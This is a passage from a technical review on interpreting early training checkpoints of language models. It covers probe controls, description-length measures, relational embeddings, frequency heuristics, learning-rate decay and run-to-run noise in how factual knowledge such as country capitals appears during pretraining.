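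Selectivity can also change the ranking of two sets of hidden states. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself. If hidden states from early checkpoints also make the input word easier to recognise, a classifier might score as well on an early checkpoint as on a late one while relying more on memorisation.

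The simplest version of this control for facts is to shuffle the answers. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) tested geographic knowledge this way, including which countries share a border. It trained the same probe on ten random shuffles of the answers and compared the errors with those from the real answers. For example, if a probe misplaces cities by 400 km on average when trained on the real answers, and by 1,000 km when trained on shuffled ones, its error is 60% lower with the real answers.

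Shuffling all the answers may be too easy a comparison, because a probe that has learned only that France is in Europe will beat it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state would lead to a successful answer, and states from some positions in the text succeeded more often than others. The study therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main results still beat this control. For capitals, the equivalent would be to shuffle the answers within each continent. A probe that has learned only the continent would then do no better on the real capitals than on the shuffled ones.

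Researchers disagree about what control tasks measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the inner workings of models, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives reasons for doubt. Its probe, which works through a prompt, got 74.48% on random word labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. It would rank as the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the study's other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task on its own. The study questions the assumption that a good score on random labels must be due to the probe. The hidden states contain the word's identity, and the random labels depend only on that.

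### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe performs and how much effort it needs. In their framing, one person has the hidden states and the labels, and wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible to another person who has only the hidden states. If a simple rule links the hidden states to the labels, both people can learn it from a few examples, and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

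In one version of the method, the labels go out in blocks. With $K$ possible labels, the first block of $t_1$ labels costs $\log_2 K$ bits each. After every block, both people train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. In this invented example, a probe takes the hidden states over country names in 800 sentences and predicts one of four continents. The random labels give each country a fixed but arbitrary continent.

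| Block | Sentences | Probability of the real label | Bits | Probability of the random label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 200 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.95 | 30 |
| Total | 800 | | 292 | | 630 |

By the last block, the probe does equally well on both because it has seen every country often enough to memorise its label. The total still differs between the two.

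Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a neural-network probe. On ELMo's first layer, the probe was 97.5% accurate on real labels and 91.9% on random ones, but the real labels took 85 kilobits to describe and the random ones 470. On the input embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% compared with 93.7%), yet the real ones still took fewer bits to describe (163 kilobits compared with 267). The description-length results were also consistent across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy depended on the design.

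### Why a map from the model is safer

An LRE is less exposed to this problem. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can fit almost any assignment of capitals to 24 countries, including a shuffled one. Testing the classifier on new countries doesn't help, because each has a capital that wasn't in the classifier's training data. An LRE can produce a capital that wasn't in its examples, because its matrix comes from the model's own computation and the model's decoder turns the result into words.

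This probe still involves some fitting, because researchers choose the layer, the scaling constant and the rank by looking at scores. These choices allow far less fitting than training a matrix does, but they can matter when there are few subjects, as with the 36 settings for capitals.

### Help from the prompt

The solved examples in an LRE prompt can supply answers that the model has not stored. If three out of five end in "guitar", an early checkpoint can answer "guitar" for the next musician by copying, and it will often be right. Copying is most likely to succeed for relations with few possible objects, while for capitals it gives a wrong answer.

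An LRE that gets better between two checkpoints could mean that the model has learned more about countries, or that it has become better at working out from examples what kind of answer the user wants. Merullo and colleagues link the close match between accuracy and causality to the idea that examples let a model find a linear map from inputs to outputs. They write that it is hard to separate the formation of LREs from the improvement in accuracy.

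Researchers could separate the two by computing the LRE with no examples, with real pairs, and with pairs that match countries with the wrong capitals. Mismatched pairs, such as Japan with Lima and Peru with Tokyo, still show that the answer is a capital. If the LRE works both with mismatched pairs and with no examples, the prompt isn't supplying the relation. If it works only with examples, the checkpoint may store what it needs about France but need the examples to select the capital. The examples must never include the object being tested.

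### Right answers without the fact

A model can also answer correctly by a rule of thumb, such as picking the more familiar name. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times as large, but OLMo-2's training text mentions France more often, roughly 212 million times compared with 67 million for Brazil. A model that follows this rule will get the question wrong but many others right, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more.

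At each checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the model's choice from three factors: how often each name had appeared so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. They then repeated the prediction, leaving out one factor at a time. If the prediction is right on 85% of questions when it uses all three factors and 65% when it leaves out frequency, then frequency adds 20 percentage points to the accuracy.

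The first experiments used small models of 163 million parameters, trained on natural text with some artificial comparison sentences added. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the models first chose by frequency, then by position in the question, and finally by the true values. With 0.01% or none, they never got past choosing by position. Changing the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often made the frequency phase much weaker. The uneven frequencies therefore at least partly caused this phase, though choosing different texts may have changed other things too.

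The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained without any added sentences. For country area, the 32-billion-parameter model began to choose by the true values after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never did.

The most useful control was to ask each question in both directions. The invented figures below assume that the more frequently mentioned country is the larger one in 70% of pairs, and that every pair appears in both orders:

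| How the model chooses | Correct when asked for the larger | Correct when asked for the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| The more frequent name | 70% | 30% |
| The first name | 50% | 50% |
| By comparing areas | 100% | 100% |

After 9 billion tokens, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those nine versions, so partial knowledge of geography would not produce this pattern. With only the first column, the frequency rule could be mistaken for such knowledge.

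A checkpoint could use a similar rule for capitals by naming the city it has seen most often with the country. That works for France and Japan but fails for Australia and Turkey. Even a finished model may do something like this with less familiar countries. Rohweder and colleagues started with 31 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, and had to drop nine because OLMo-3-7B gave the same city as both the capital and the largest city.

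If the right candidates in a ranking test are usually more common names than the wrong ones, a probe like Gekhman and colleagues' could rank the candidates correctly by familiarity. Matching right and wrong candidates by name frequency would prevent that.

### When the probe fails but the fact is there

A failed probe doesn't prove that a fact is missing, because a linear probe can only find information that is arranged linearly. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state encode a country's continent, with Europe at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and Asia at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four points correctly. The continent can still be recovered by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for Europe and −1 for Asia.

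Something like this happens in real models. Hewitt and Liang tested whether ELMo encodes which words in a sentence depend on which. A neural-network probe still did better than the simpler kind after they had tuned both for selectivity (92.8% and 91.0%). They concluded that the simpler probe can't extract some of the information about sentence structure. For facts, the clearest warning is that OLMo-7B could name constellations without a good LRE.

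A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong part of the model. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) compared internal signals in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence with blanks for two names, let it fill in the first, and read its signals just before the second. They then trained a linear probe to identify which of five relations the sentence expressed, using five examples of each. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

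| What the probe reads | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Contribution of each attention head | 90% to 91% |
| Whole output of the attention layer | 75% to 87% |
| What each head takes from the first name only | 65% |

So the signal for the relation is spread across the sentence, and a probe limited to information from the subject misses much of it. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which information from "France" and "capital of" reaches the final position in separate steps. At an early checkpoint, a probe over "France" could detect the associated facts without showing whether the model can select the one that answers the question.

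This experiment measures how well the model represents the relation, which it could get from the sentence, not whether it has stored the fact. With 16 possible relations, the probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 99% for constellations and 40% for "part of". Constellations were the easiest relation to recognise here, although the LRE from star to constellation works badly in OLMo-7B. The models and data differ, but recognising a relation is clearly different from having a linear map for it.

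Popovič and Färber also checked whether their probes relied on telltale words, such as "bridge" for the relation "crosses". Only 5% to 8% of the wrong predictions fitted that explanation well. They report this figure only for errors, so telltale words could still have produced some of the right answers. They add that linear probes may miss mechanisms that are more spread out or non-linear.

The choice of comparison subjects can also hide a fact. When Rohweder and colleagues applied the entity lens to French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the eight people used for comparison spoke other languages. It fell to 665 when those eight also spoke French, because subtracting them removed what all the speakers had in common. Without the subtraction, the word stayed at ranks 64 and 55.

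When part of a name also refers to something else, the probe may be working properly but on the wrong subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gave words about machining, because CNC also stands for computerised machine control.

### How to probe an early checkpoint

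For a relation such as countries and capitals, these checks add up to a fairly short procedure:

1. Fix the countries, prompts and scoring rule in advance, and use them at every checkpoint. Include countries whose capital isn't their best-known city. Choose the layer and other settings on one half of the countries and report scores for the other half.
2. List the checkpoint's own answers before running any probe. If one answer accounts for most of them, faithfulness will mean little. Check for shared first tokens and for bare spaces.
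3. Compute the LRE from other countries and compare the probability it gives to Paris for France with the probability it gives to Paris for the rest.
4. Repeat this with the neutral prompt, with no examples, and with mismatched examples, to separate a stored capital from a general association or help from the prompt.
5. Run the same probe on the untrained checkpoint. If the probe is a trained classifier, also train it on answers shuffled within continents.
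6. Edit the hidden state towards the true capital of another country, using only edits whose target differs from the checkpoint's current answer. Count an edit as a success only if the target becomes the top answer.
7. If the probe finds nothing, try other layers and positions, then a small non-linear probe with its own shuffled control. If that fails too, report which tests failed, and don't conclude that the fact is absent.

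## Do findings from early checkpoints hold for the finished model?

The result of even a careful probe applies only to the checkpoint it came from. A checkpoint saved 40 billion tokens into a longer run also differs from a model whose whole run was 40 billion tokens. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model in *EvoLM*. They took the checkpoints at 20 and 40 billion tokens from a run of 160 billion, and they also trained models whose whole run was 20 or 40 billion tokens. They gave all four models six tests, mostly of common sense and school science, then fine-tuned each one on 100,000 maths questions with answers and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

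| Model | Average on six tests | MATH level 1, at least one of 16 tries right | MATH level 2, at least one of 16 tries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run of 20 billion | 46.43% | 17.85% | 15.10% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.07% | 11.44% | 12.64% |
| Full run of 40 billion | 49.38% | 17.96% | 14.88% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.06% | 9.38% | 8.72% |

The checkpoints did worse in every comparison. The gaps on the six tests are only about 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with one run of each kind. The maths gaps are much larger, but the checkpoint at 40 billion tokens did worse than the one at 20 billion, so these scores are noisy too. Qi and colleagues attribute the gaps to the checkpoints' lack of learning-rate decay and repeated data, but their comparison can't separate the two causes.

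### What learning-rate decay does

At each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of text, calculates which change in the weights would lower the loss on that batch, and multiplies the change by the learning rate. In its simplest form, the step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ the learning rate and $g$ the slope of the loss on the batch. One batch may contain three sentences about London and none about Paris, and the next batch the reverse, so the corrections partly contradict each other. At a high rate the weights make fast progress but keep swinging back and forth. Developers therefore lower the rate as training goes on, which is learning-rate decay.

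On the common cosine schedule, leaving out a short warm-up at the start, the rate after $t$ of $T$ tokens is

$$\eta(t) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

After 40 billion tokens, the learning rate is still at 85% of its maximum in a run planned for 160 billion tokens, but it has fallen to zero in a run planned for 40 billion.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss to a steep valley with a river along the bottom. Moving down the river is lasting progress, and swinging up the hillsides adds extra loss. For a simplified valley, they prove that the expected loss is roughly

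$$L \approx L_{\text{river}} + \frac{d-1}{2}\,\eta\,\sigma^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights and $\sigma$ is the size of the random part of the corrections. Lowering $\eta$ shrinks the second term and reveals progress the model had already made. To check this, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 at a constant rate and measured the loss along a straight line between its weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as height does between two points on opposite sides of a valley. When they lowered the rate from 20 billion tokens onwards, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line.

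An invented example shows how this could affect a fact. Suppose a model's score for Paris averages 0.5 higher than its score for London, but the difference swings with a standard deviation of 1.0. A checkpoint saved at a random moment would rank London above Paris 31% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' valley, a learning rate 25 times lower cuts the swings to a fifth. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the model would rank London first less than 1% of the time, even if it had read nothing more about Paris.

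A short learning-rate decay seems to be enough to match a full cosine schedule. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a constant rate followed by a decay over less than 20% of the steps can reach the same final loss. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), weighted averages of neighbouring checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher on 12 tests than individual checkpoints from the constant phase. The difference had largely disappeared by the end of the decay, which took up the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens.

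### Does a high learning rate hide facts?

If a checkpoint scores lower on general tests because its learning rate has not yet decayed, it may also answer questions about capitals worse than its stored knowledge would allow. This is an inference from training loss and general test scores, and the evidence on facts specifically is mixed.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* gives some support to the idea that high learning rates can hide facts a model has stored. The study continued training a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model at nine learning rates. Scores on questions about the news peaked at a moderate rate and collapsed at higher ones, while general accuracy improved at some of those higher rates. But the model had already finished its main training, so the high rates may have erased facts instead of hiding them.

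Wen and colleagues hypothesize that facts need learning-rate decay less than other text does. They picture the loss as a river valley and suggest that a word the context makes almost certain belongs to the river, while the many possible words after "I am" make up the hillsides. They demonstrated this in a toy language of cities and residents' names. During the constant-learning-rate phase, the model learned the cities in which nearly everyone has the same name. But each city in that model has its own weights. In a language model, training on unrelated sentences also changes the weights that store Paris as the capital of France, so a half-learned capital could still move in and out of first place among the model's predictions.

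Researchers could test this by branching off from an early checkpoint, lowering the learning rate to zero over a few billion tokens and asking the same questions again. The model trains on new text during the decay, so a second branch should train on the same text with the learning rate held constant. Researchers should also remove any passage that mentions the tested pairs. If accuracy were 40% at the checkpoint, 42% on the constant branch and 52% on the decayed one, decay would account for 10 points. The checkpoint would then have favoured many right answers too weakly or too unsteadily to output them. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes dedicated decay runs as the conventional way to judge intermediate checkpoints.

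Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, offer a cheaper version that needs no further training. Take four checkpoints in a row, where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are the total corrections between them, and average their weights:

$$\frac{\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3}{4} = \theta_0 - \frac{3}{4}g_1 - \frac{1}{2}g_2 - \frac{1}{4}g_3$$

Each correction counts less in the average than the one before, much as it would with a falling learning rate. For a model with 16.3 billion parameters, averaging gave a slightly better overall score than real decay (63.95 compared with 62.67). Anyone can average public checkpoints, and the result contains nothing from text that came after the last one. Averaging only approximates decay, because in a real decay each correction would start from different weights. Very early in training, when the weights are changing fast, an average may also be worse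 because it includes older copies.

Learning-rate decay also complicates comparisons between checkpoints from the same run. On a cosine schedule, a later checkpoint has trained on more text and fluctuates less. The Wikipedia model of Gottesman and colleagues learned the most facts in its last interval, when its learning rate was lowest, and it may have nearly learned some of them earlier. Developers often also switch to higher-quality text during the decay, as Tian and colleagues did, so a late jump in recall could come from the text.

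### The parts that retrieve a fact can change

For claims about mechanism, the main worry is that the model may later use different components for the same fact. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed 160 facts through 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, from 20 to 838 billion tokens, and then in the final model at 2,731 billion. They worked backwards from each token of a sentence to find the attention heads and MLPs (also called feed-forward layers) that contributed noticeably to it. They sorted these components into four roles:

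- General components contribute throughout the sentence.
- Entity components contribute at the subject and the answer.
- Relation-answer components contribute at the answers of one relation, such as capitals.
- Fact-answer components contribute at the answer to a single fact.

An attention head qualified for a role if it contributed to more than 10% of the relevant tokens, and it received the broadest role it qualified for. A head that contributed to 5% of all tokens, 8% of subjects and answers, and 30% of the answers about capitals would be a relation-answer head.

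The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Early on, 94 of the 113 were general heads, which remained fairly consistent. Fact-answer heads increased from 11 to 99 and changed the most. The overlap between the fact-answer heads in the last snapshot and those in the final model was only 0.2 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either). Two sets of 99 heads with that overlap would share 33. The last snapshot, which Hakimi and colleagues describe as the one just before the final model, comes less than a third of the way through training, so the heads had another 1.9 trillion tokens in which to change.

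Some of the turnover is probably noise. A fact-answer role can depend on a single token, while a general role depends on every token in 160 sentences. Hakimi and colleagues counted more than 400 switches from inactive to fact-answer between 419 and 838 billion training tokens, and more than 400 in the other direction, which suggests that many heads were close to the threshold.

The MLPs appeared steadier. All 32 were active throughout and most were general, though many moved to relation-answer roles after about 150 billion tokens, around when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues caution that they used a much higher threshold for MLPs (90%) and that each MLP contains many neurons, which could change roles even if the layer as a whole does not.

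A researcher who finds the heads that retrieve "Paris" in a checkpoint at 100 billion tokens can't assume that the finished model uses the same ones. The broad route that Geva and colleagues describe, in which attention extracts the answer from the hidden state at "France", could remain even if different heads perform this step. The finding about which heads are involved is much less secure, and anyone who wants to edit the finished model would have to locate them again.

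The study also found that OLMo-7B learned locations before names. Accuracy first reached 80% after 104 billion tokens for locations and after 293 billion for names of authors, directors and chief executives. From about 272 billion tokens, the right name was usually among the model's ten most probable answers, so by then many of its mistakes came from giving the right name too little probability. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because the training text contains many more prominent people than places. But their "location" group also includes sports and official languages, which have few possible answers. The number of plausible answers may therefore matter more than whether the answer is a place.

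### The same training with a different seed

All of these findings come from a single run of OLMo-7B. To see how much depends on the run, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and how the text is divided into batches.

For a given size, accuracy was similar across nearly all runs. The answers to individual questions varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

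$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

On two science tests, kappa, which measures agreement between runs beyond chance, settled at about 0.5. If two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Two models can therefore know a similar number of things but not the same ones. Kappa was highest, at about 0.7, around step 1,000, when the models had barely started to learn. The researchers think that all the runs were then choosing the same wrong answers by default, so agreement between early checkpoints isn't evidence of shared knowledge.

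The general course of training was more repeatable. Probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and names, improved at about the same stages in models of every size. Reusing a probe at another checkpoint is risky, though, because the directions that probes found at consecutive checkpoints differed by about 20 degrees even at the end of training. An LRE computed at an early checkpoint is likewise specific to that checkpoint's hidden states, so researchers should recompute it for the finished model.

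In two of the ten largest runs, the loss jumped suddenly and accuracy fell. A researcher who had only one of those two runs might mistake its peculiarities for a general feature of learning. The models are small and the tests don't measure recall of capitals, so it's unclear how much disagreement about such facts there would be among larger models.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Answers also change from one checkpoint to the next within a run. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tested seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Answers to many questions kept switching between right and wrong long after early training, and larger models were no steadier. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints made the scores more stable, as *MaP* (2025) also found.

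This matters for any study that dates a fact by its first correct answer. Suppose a checkpoint gives the right answer 10% of the time by luck, independently of the others. Over 40 checkpoints, the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.9^{40} \approx 0.99$$

Nearly every such fact would seem to have arrived at some point. Requiring three correct checkpoints in a row makes this much less likely.

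Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that researchers with only one training run can estimate how noisy a test's scores are from how much they vary between neighbouring checkpoints. In a 1-billion-parameter model, scores on a science test varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different initial weights and ten with the text in a different order. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these runs ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86).

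### When two abilities seem to arrive together

Suppose a model starts completing sentences about capitals after 45 billion tokens, and its LRE for capitals starts working after 95 billion. Merullo and colleagues used checkpoints at 41 and 104 billion tokens, with none in between, so both changes would first appear at 104 billion. Hakimi and colleagues had snapshots about every 21 billion tokens, which would be close enough together to show which change came first.

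| Tokens (billions) | Completes capitals | LRE works | In the wider series | In the closer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 62 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 83 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 104 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two abilities appear 50 billion tokens apart, and the series with closely spaced checkpoints shows which comes first. In the series with widely spaced checkpoints, both are absent at 41 billion tokens and present at 104 billion, so they seem to arrive together.

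Mixing the two series can also make one ability seem to arrive before the other when it didn't. If both arrived at 60 billion tokens, a study that tested completion on the closer series and the LRE on the wider one would date them to 62 billion and 104 billion tokens. A series can only show that an ability arrived somewhere between the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it. The order of two abilities is clear only when those intervals don't overlap.

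A study's findings also depend on which checkpoints it tested. To save computation, van der Wal and colleagues skipped most of Pythia's checkpoints. After step 1,000, they measured accuracy and agreement between runs only at steps 3,000, 13,000 and every 10,000 steps after that. Their finding that agreement settled around step 10,000 therefore rests on tests at steps 3,000 and 13,000.

Researchers can fill a gap between checkpoints by resuming training from a saved copy and saving more often. To reproduce the original run, they need the same batches and the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights). *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) urges developers to release this state with the weights from before the learning-rate decay, though for fine-tuning, which it predicts will work better from those weights than from the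 finished model. The maths scores in *EvoLM* seem to conflict with that prediction.

### Which findings carry over

Comparisons of exposure within a single checkpoint are the most likely to hold for the finished model. A relation whose pairs have co-occurred 5,000 times may have a good LRE when one whose pairs have co-occurred 20 times does not. Both come from the same run at the same learning rate, so neither the seed nor the missing learning-rate decay easily explains the difference. Merullo and colleagues found similar frequency thresholds early and late in training, which is further evidence that the learning rate isn't the cause. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that decay lowered the loss by a nearly constant 2.45% and didn't change which training settings worked best. This is only indirect support, because those models don't generate text one token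 after another. Even a constant reduction in loss could change accuracy unevenly, since it would help most with facts whose right answer already ranks near the top. The ranking of relations is therefore more likely to hold than the size of the gaps between them.

A finding that a model learns one thing before another carries over if the gap between them is much wider than the spacing of the checkpoints and the same order appears in other runs. The finding that models learn grammar before facts meets both conditions. The finding that they learn locations before names meets the first, since about nine checkpoints separate the two, but it rests on one run and only three relations with names.

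If a checkpoint consistently gives a fact correctly under the usual controls, it had stored that fact by then. Models can forget facts later in training, so the finished model needs its own test. The point in training at which a model learned a particular fact is much less likely to hold for another run. A checkpoint's score also can't substitute for testing a model trained only on that much text.

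Failures at an early checkpoint are the findings least likely to hold for the finished model. A checkpoint may answer "London" instead of "Paris" because it hasn't learned the fact, but a high learning rate, a temporary fluctuation in training or an unusual run could produce the same error. Before concluding that the fact is missing, a researcher should at least average several neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the question.
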